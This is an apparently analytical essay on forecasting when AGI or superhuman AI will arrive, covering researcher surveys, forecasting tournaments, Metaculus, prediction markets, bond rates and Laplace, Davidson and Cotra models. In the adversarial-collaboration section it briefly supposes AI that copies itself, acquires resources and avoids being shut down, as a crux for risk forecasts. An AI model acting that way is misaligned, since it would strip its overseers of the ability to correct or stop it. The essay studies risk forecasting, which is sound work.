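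Part of the gap could arise because AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption when it asked about HLMI, but not when it asked about FAOL. Someone who feared a nuclear war might therefore have given a later date for FAOL. But this probably explains little of the gap. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s but FAOL only a 10% chance by 2037. For the assumption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to think a major disruption of science before 2037 was at least 60% likely, and few people are that pessimistic.

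A more plausible explanation is that the two questions brought different things to mind. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about particular ones, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work will have thought of obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The estimate for HLMI was about 25% by roughly the same time, even though HLMI would have to be able to do AI research too.

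People may also think an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for a patient over many years, but "every task" would seem to include that. Portfolio reports that the gap was still 56 years in the latest survey, and that AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large.

It is hard to say which of the two dates is closer to what researchers really expect. One argument for the earlier date is that it comes from a simpler question that more people answered. But the later date may be more reliable because thinking about concrete jobs helps people notice what a machine would have to do, though it may also lead them to underestimate a technology that improves at many jobs at once. I suspect most respondents had no settled view about the date and worked one out on the spot from whatever the question suggested.

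Both events are harder to achieve than superhuman AI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the 2023 results, thezvi points out that HLMI covers all tasks, including physical ones, so a machine that was better than every scientist at research but couldn't do plumbing would not count. Superhuman AI only has to surpass humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, at any cost. If the researchers are right about HLMI, superhuman AI could come years before it, but forecasts for AI Impacts' two events don't give a date for superhuman AI.

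### A year or a probability

Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that respondents asked to name years gave an even chance of HLMI after 29 years, or about 2051, while those asked to name probabilities gave an even chance after 46 years, or about 2068. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2016. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

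Curve fitting may be part of the reason. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years and a 19% chance within 20. This fits a steady chance of about 1% a year, which gives a cumulative chance of 50% after 66 years. But if AI Impacts had asked her directly when the chance would reach 50%, she might have said 40 years. People also tend to give low probabilities for anything that sounds extraordinary. They can't do this when asked to name a year for a 50% chance, though they can still choose a distant one.

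Neither asking for years nor asking for probabilities is clearly the right form of the question, and AI Impacts combines the answers to both. Its 2022 date of 2059 lies between the two results, so it depends on how many people got each form. Comparing a survey that asked only for years with one that asked only for probabilities might show an apparent 17-year shift in opinion even if nobody had changed their mind.

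These effects are large compared with the effect of events. The date for HLMI moved 19 years between 2016 and the end of 2024, a period that includes the arrival of useful chatbots. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date by 56 years in the latest survey. I therefore put very little weight on the exact year in any of these results. Changes within one series are more informative, because AI Impacts kept the wording much the same. Both dates have moved closer since 2022, so researchers clearly expect these machines sooner than they did.

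### Who answers, and who doesn't

For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents were left.

Respondents gave HLMI by 2042 an average probability of 50%. Suppose they were a tenth of the researchers invited. The average for everyone invited would then be 5% if all the non-respondents thought HLMI by 2042 was impossible, and 95% if they all thought it was certain. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the replies alone can't rule out any average in between. For instance, if the non-respondents' average was 35%, the overall average would be 36.5%, and the year by which the whole group gave HLMI a 50% chance would be later than 2042.

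People who think the subject is silly may be less likely to reply to surveys about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI who had given a keynote at one of Müller and Bostrom's conferences, refused to answer their survey. He told them that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire" and that even formulating it was a waste of time. If many sceptics feel as Dreyfus did, surveys will give dates that are too early.

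To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from two of their groups and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited authors group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, while the one from the philosophy conference gave a later date for a 50% chance than that group's median. These replies give no sign that non-respondents were sceptics, but three are too few to support a conclusion, especially since the other 25 ignored even a personal request.

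AI Impacts offered respondents to its 2023 survey $50 each, or about $139,000 in total. For the same money, it could have offered $200 each to a much smaller random sample and put more effort into reminders. Seven hundred replies from a thousand people would be better evidence than 2,778 replies from more than six times that many people, because those who don't reply may differ from those who do, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

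Portfolio says that AI Impacts' surveys are likely to under-represent people at the frontier AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. These people see new systems months before anyone else, but they also have incentives to believe in them, such as company shares. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years. Including more of their staff would therefore probably make the forecast dates earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

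Being an AI researcher also doesn't make someone good at forecasting AI. Most respondents work on narrow technical problems and have no particular reason to think about how fast the whole field is progressing. In 2022, they expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. But they do know what current systems get wrong and how hard past improvements were, so their forecasts are still worth considering.

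### Whether researchers think it will ever happen

Surveys give much more consistent evidence about whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will ever exist than about when. The best evidence on whether it will comes from Müller and Bostrom's poll, which asked when HLMI would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely and let respondents tick "never". Of the 170 respondents, 2 (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% mark, 7 (4.1%) for the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% mark. So about five in six thought that HLMI was at least 90% likely to exist eventually.

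Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which makes their 90% date too early. Their median of 2075 covers only the 142 people who named a year. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through those 142 answers in date order, so it is later than 2075. The 50% date would barely change, because so few people answered "never" for it.

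All these answers assume that science continues without major disruption. A nuclear war that ended research would break that assumption, but it is less clear whether a worldwide ban on advanced AI would, because the rest of science could continue. If a respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance without disruption, and thought there was a 20% chance of a disruption that ended AI research for good, her overall probability would be 72%. The poll is therefore good evidence that these researchers thought HLMI was possible and that people would build it if work continued long enough. It is much weaker evidence about whether work will continue that long, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

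An older poll gave a very different result. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, asked when machines would at the earliest "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said never and another 41% said in more than 50 years. Many prominent AI researchers attended the conference. Wording probably explains part of the difference here too, because "every other aspect of human intelligence" could include understanding or even consciousness, which someone might think a machine lacked even if it did most jobs well.

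The AI Impacts dates can't show whether superhuman AI will eventually arrive, even though thousands of people contributed to them. AI Impacts needs some curve to get a date, and the gamma curve it fits always approaches 100% over time. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist, the fitted curve still treats its arrival as certain, only later. This may distort estimates for the next few decades very little, but the eventual rise to 100% comes from the formula, not from the researchers' answers.

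In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a smaller, more recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This matches a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only four respondents (3.9%) said that nobody could ever build AGI.

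The same poll shows little agreement on what counts as AGI. Four of the 103 respondents thought AGI was impossible, while 22.3% thought it already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so about two-thirds thought it had arrived or would arrive within five years. With a sample this small, chance alone could move the 22.3% by about eight points in either direction. The sample also included anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, even an unreviewed one.

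Some answers also contradict each other. Twenty-three people said that AGI exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three must believe that AGI exists without being sure that the methods that produced it are enough. Just over half said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

Cybernews also asked about artificial superintelligence, which it defined as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. This is closer to superhuman AI, and respondents were more cautious about it. Only 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought it would require a breakthrough. If they are right, even researchers who believe the breakthrough will come may have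 no good way to predict when.

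## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction markets

People who answer a survey usually spend a few minutes on each question, don't hear why others answered differently, and never learn whether they were right. To improve on this, organisers of forecasting tournaments and panels write resolution criteria, which state in advance exactly what would count as the event happening. They also let people revise their forecasts as news comes in, get them to exchange reasons, and score everyone once the outcome is known, though scoring is the hardest of these steps for superhuman AI.

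### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question it is

score = (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

This rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states f, she should expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

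Her choice of f affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when f equals p. She therefore can't improve her expected score by exaggerating or hedging.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and named the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters". The questions they forecast resolved within about two years.

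A score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, where lower is better. If the real chance was 10%, the first forecast was right, but the second would still score better nine times out of ten. If two forecasters give these same forecasts for a series of independent events, each with a real chance of 10%, the one who says 1% has a 35% chance of being ahead after ten events and about a 6% chance after a hundred.

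Superhuman AI can arrive for the first time only once. Asking forecasters about many years doesn't provide many independent tests of their accuracy, because someone who is too confident about 2035 will probably be too confident about 2036 as well.

Scoring is even less informative about very small probabilities. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute describes a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the institute showed them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. If humanity survives the century, the Brier scores of those two answers will differ by 0.0004. Few people give superhuman AI such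 a tiny chance, so a list like this would probably change estimates of that chance less.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They mostly debated disasters, but the institute also asked them when advanced AI would arrive.

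Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. In the third stage, the institute merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the last stage each team saw other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. Someone can do this well while disagreeing with everyone if she understands what they think. Hadshar, who wrote up results with the institute, reports that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether they are more accurate over decades.

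One AI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Another asked for the date of the first "advanced AI", a single system that could do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar gives these medians:

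| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Year of the first advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |

The resolution criteria are much more precise than "human-level AI", but the samples are small. About 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of those experts specialised in AI. Individual forecasters were also very uncertain about the date. The superforecasters' median 5% point was 2035, and their median 95% point was 2120.

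Precise criteria help only if they describe the event people care about. In a survey after the tournament, the institute defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Linear interpolation between their tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance of Bostrom's affirmation by the same year. The later survey had no reward for accuracy and no discussion, but the stricter definition probably explains most of the difference.

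The same survey produced inconsistent forecasts. It defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output grows by more than 15% in a year. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070, but when asked about the same growth by 2100, without the AI label, they gave 3%. Experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The chance by 2100 should be at least as high as the chance by 2070, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If each person's answers had been consistent, the medians would have been too. Careful forecasters with a proven record evidently make the same kind of mistake about distant events as the researchers who gave different dates for every task and every occupation.

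### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger told Rodriguez that he wouldn't put much weight on even this convergence, since other news at the time could explain it.

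Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they recall hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The groups also differed in background as well as expertise. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

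Karger and colleagues suggest instead that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. This would explain why the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But those participants may also have sincerely believed that AI will become dangerous only later, so the pattern doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

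The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a format designed to address most of these complaints. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

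The two groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this roughly a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.1% to 1%. The institute calculated that resolving one of the best cruxes would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups' estimates.

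Both groups thought AI close to superhuman was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that people would by then build AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, or that many less common tasks would still need people.

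The sample was only 22 people, whom the institute chose for their disagreement about risk, so 90% isn't a good estimate of what forecasters in general believe. But their answers show that someone can expect superhuman AI this century and still think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely in that time.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters and a large group from the public. The panel can ask the same people again, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. About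 three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also estimated when this would happen, assuming it did.

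The median expert gave an 80% chance and, given that it happens, a median year of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Readers who see only "AGI by 2050" may take it to mean a 50% chance, but the year applies only if the event happens this century. The overall chance by 2050 is about

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40%. The experts' other conditional dates, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, translate into overall chances of about 20% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the headline date.

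These figures are approximate because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the products, which depends on which answers came from the same person. Suppose three experts give chances of 95%, 80% and 30% that AGI arrives this century, and chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. If the experts gave both sets of answers in the order listed, their overall chances by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. If their answers to the second question were instead 50%, 90% and 20%, in that order, the median is 47.5%.

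The panel's estimate of 2057 or 2058 is about 15 years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts reports for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though the panel's AGI is mostly easier to achieve. It doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a person. The panel would take some time to agree that AGI exists, but hardly 15 years. The gap is more likely to exist because many panel members don't do AI research, and because the panel's much longer definition makes people think of more obstacles.

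Panelists also disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if every expert adopted the average view, their forecasts would still cover a wide range of outcomes.

Resolving a question by the panel's own agreement makes clear who decides the outcome, but the forecasts can be misread. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics objected. A forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of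 the panelists to call it rapid. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks directly for a probability.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and update them as often as they like. Forecasters compete for points and a place in the rankings instead of money. The site has two long-running questions about AGI, and both require a single system to meet all of the question's conditions.

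To count as "weakly general AI", a system must pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and sound, score highly on an exam covering many subjects, score at least 90% on interview-level programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

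Neither forecast is about superhuman AI. A system could meet the first set of conditions and still be worse than people at most jobs. The second set includes robotics, which superhuman AI doesn't need, and doesn't test whether a system can run a company or do original research.

The criteria can also delay resolution for reasons that have little to do with ability. For the weaker question, the system must have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet probably exceeds that limit, so it might fail this condition even if it could prove new theorems. Someone also has to run all the tests on one system, so the median date depends partly on when forecasters expect that to happen.

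At the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, Hadshar recorded Metaculus medians of 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the harder one. The harder question's median fell to about 2031 by early 2025, then rose to about 2033 by the start of 2026. Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed it at October 2032 in July 2026. The weaker question's median was around 2027 in early 2025 and rose to August 2028 by July 2026. The large move came before 2025, and forecasters then became slightly more cautious while METR and Epoch were recording fast progress.

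One reason may be that AGI has not yet arrived. If someone thinks the chance is the same every year, her median date moves a year later for each year that passes without AGI. Another reason may be that the harder question requires a robot that can build a model car, and progress in language models doesn't help much in predicting when one will exist.

Sarma and colleagues count the shift towards earlier dates on Metaculus as evidence because surveys and models moved in the same direction, but these methods aren't independent. A team in the persuasion tournament cited Metaculus, AI Impacts and dates published by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as reasons for its own forecast, and people on Metaculus read the same sources. An error in one estimate may therefore spread to the others.

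### Why markets price distant events badly

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 20 cents and someone thinks the event has a 30% chance, she can expect to profit by buying it. Her purchase pushes the price up, so the price should end up close to the probability that the best-informed traders would give.

Prediction markets work well for next month's election but badly for an event decades away, because traders' money earns no interest until the contract pays out. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if people have built superhuman AI by then, and it costs 20 cents at the end of 2026. A trader who knew that the chance was 40% could expect to double her money, but over 24 years that is only 2.9% a year, less than a government bond paying 4%. If she knew that the chance was 10%, she could buy the opposite contract for 80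 cents, but she would expect a return of only about 0.5% a year. Buying at 20 cents beats the 4% bond only if the chance is above 51%, and betting against superhuman AI at 80 cents never does. The price could therefore stay at 20 cents even if informed traders strongly disagreed with it.

Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money tied up in bets, as the American exchange Kalshi began to do in 2024. Other problems are harder to fix. If superhuman AI made everyone rich, or killed everyone, winnings from betting on it would be worth little or nothing, so traders would pay too little for the contract. Traders also have to trust that the exchange will still exist in 2050 and will judge a disputed result fairly.

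### Interest rates as a forecast

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish avoid thin markets by looking at one of the largest there is. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first published in 2023, they try to infer what investors expect from the interest rate on long-term government bonds after inflation. In a standard economic model this rate is roughly

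r = d + γ·g + m

where d is how much people prefer money now to money later, g is expected growth in consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save. If they expect it to kill them, they also have less reason to save. In both cases borrowers have to offer higher interest, so the method doesn't depend on whether AI turns out well.

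Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. In early 2023 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of about 1.5%. They concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within the next few decades, and that anyone who did could profit by betting on higher rates.

This evidence is better against near-certainty than against a moderate probability. If d is 1%, γ is 1 and normal growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were sure that AI would raise growth to 30% a year in 20 years, the rate on a 30-year bond would be about 12%. If investors gave this a 50% chance, the rate would be 5.1%, and at a 10% chance it would be only 3.3%. The effect is small because a bond's fixed payment would be worth very little to investors who had become enormously rich, so that scenario adds little to what they will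 pay for the bond today. An increase of 0.3 percentage points is easy to miss among the other things that affect interest rates, such as government debt and central bank policy.

By 2025 the real rate on 30-year US bonds had risen to about 2.5%, but AI may have had little to do with it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. One would expect them to rise if each new model had led investors to expect explosive growth.

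Bond rates also measure expected growth or extinction, so they provide little evidence about superhuman AI that arrives without either. Current spending on data centres suggests that investors expect AI to earn its makers hundreds of billions of dollars, but they can expect this without expecting the whole economy to grow at 30% a year.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them with ForecastBench, a set of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* uses the benchmark to assess two conflicting predictions of how long AI would take to match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver predicted 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. In October 2025 superforecasters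 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101 (lower is better). Based on the trend at the time, the institute expected the scores to be equal around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028, which favours Cowen's prediction.

A commenter objected that the institute was comparing one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members because their errors partly cancel out, so a model that loses to the median may already match a typical superforecaster. AI forecasters have also done well in open competition. In Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, a system built by the British start-up Mantic finished eighth out of more than 500 entrants.

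These systems can answer the same question in hundreds of different wordings, which would show how much a forecast depends on the wording. They could also check a set of answers for contradictions such as the one between 2070 and 2100. But their good scores, like those of superforecasters, come from questions that resolve soon, and nobody has tested them over decades. Language models are also trained on published forecasts of superhuman AI, so their own forecasts aren't independent of those.

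## Models that calculate a date or a probability

A model calculates a date or a probability for superhuman AI from stated assumptions, so a reader who doubts the result can change an assumption and recalculate. Surveys and panels collect people's estimates but seldom show how anyone reached them. The simplest models assume almost nothing about AI except that people have long tried to build it and have not succeeded.

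### Seventy years of failure

AI became a field at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so by 2026 researchers had failed to build AGI for 70 years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for reasoning from a record like this. Suppose every year has the same chance of success, p, and nobody has any idea what p is, so at the outset every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/72 after 70 failures. The chance of ten more failures is

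71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That is 88%, which leaves a 12% chance of success in the next ten years. Over the 74 years to 2100, the chance of success is 74/145, or 51%.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts with this calculation and then describes two problems with it. A uniform prior gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. If each month counts as an attempt, instead of each year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

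Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure, but chooses the chance of success in the first year, 1/N, by looking at other technologies. After n failures, the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v measures how firmly someone holds the initial estimate. A small v means that failures lower the estimate quickly. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. With v equal to 1, the chance of success within m more years is

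m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Here are the forecasts for several values of N after the same 70 failures:

| Chance of success in the first year | Within 10 years of 2026 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 51% |
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 6% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the results differ only because of the starting estimate. Seventy years without AGI lower a first-year chance of 1 in 300 only to a yearly chance of 1 in 370. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries has little reason to be surprised that it hasn't arrived in 70 years.

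Allowing for the possibility that AGI can't be built can reverse which of two forecasters is more optimistic. Suppose that in 1956 two people each thought there was a 10% chance that it was impossible. For the remaining 90%, one used Laplace's rule and the other used a first-year chance of 1 in 300. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 70 straight years of failure was only 1 in 71, so the first person, who started out more optimistic, should now be 89% sure that AGI is impossible and give it a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next ten years. The second person should now put the chance that it is impossible at only 12%, and the chance that it arrives in the next ten years at 2.3%. If neither had allowed for impossibility, both would now be certain that AGI will arrive eventually, because the formula, like the gamma curve that AI Impacts fits to survey answers, always approaches 100%.

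Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost. To estimate the chance of developing AGI in the first year of research, he looked at four reference classes. He thinks the most relevant is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he infers a cautious first-year chance of 1 in 300. Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130. Finally, giving every ambitious project now under way a high chance would imply an implausible number of transformations each decade, so he suggests an upper limit of 1 in 100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from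 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

Counting years treats a year in the 1970s, when the field was small, as equal to a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore also measured attempts by the amount of work AI researchers do and by the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so many attempts would fall in the near future. At the end of 2020, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He combined these, with an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

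*Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains the method with diagrams. A commenter on it objects that nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might require, and he thinks other ways would give similar results from similar inputs. That seems right, but the inputs are still as uncertain as before.

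The more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately uses very little evidence. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI doesn't exist yet. This person can't tell whether AI has stagnated or is proving new theorems. The 8% is a good answer to the claim that AGI by 2036 is too outlandish to consider without overwhelming evidence, but as a forecast made in 2026, it leaves out most of the evidence.

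### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, finished a draft report on "biological anchors", which used the brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI by estimating when someone could afford to train it, based on how much computation training would take, the price of computation, and the most anyone would spend.

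The amount of computation needed was the hardest to estimate. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so training a machine with as much computation as a person uses in growing up would take about 10²⁴ calculations. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history may have done about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates between these two. For these, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain, and estimated the training it would need from how existing networks learn. The result depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did, which might be seconds or years.

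Weighting the anchors gives a probability distribution for C, the number of calculations that training would take with the methods of 2020. The chance that someone can afford it by year t is then

P(t) = Pr[C ≤ S(t) · h(t) · a(t)]

where S(t) is the largest budget in dollars, h(t) is the number of calculations that a dollar buys, and a(t) is the saving from better algorithms. For example, a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ calculations in 2020, so $1 billion would have bought about 10²⁶. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the largest budget to be $1 billion in 2025 and then to double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of American output. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

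An obvious objection is that the two extreme anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. On Cotra's assumptions, the amount of effective computation that developers could afford would double about 1.3 times a year until spending reached its limit. At that rate, covering 17 orders of magnitude would take about 56 doublings, or 43 years. Two people could therefore agree about chips, algorithms and budgets but disagree about the date by more than four decades, if one trusted the lifetime anchor and the other trusted the evolution anchor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that machines use computation so differently from brains that none of these figures is much help in estimating how much machines need.

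GPT-4 is evidence against the smallest anchor, at least in its simplest form. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, twenty times the lifetime figure, but the model did not transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had given that anchor only about 5% of the weight, so this evidence has little effect on her overall forecast.

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and gave it about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One reason, which didn't depend on any new measurement, was that she had lowered the bar for what the AI must be able to do at first. She now required only that it could automate research and development, because she expected such AI to soon bring about the rest of the transformation.

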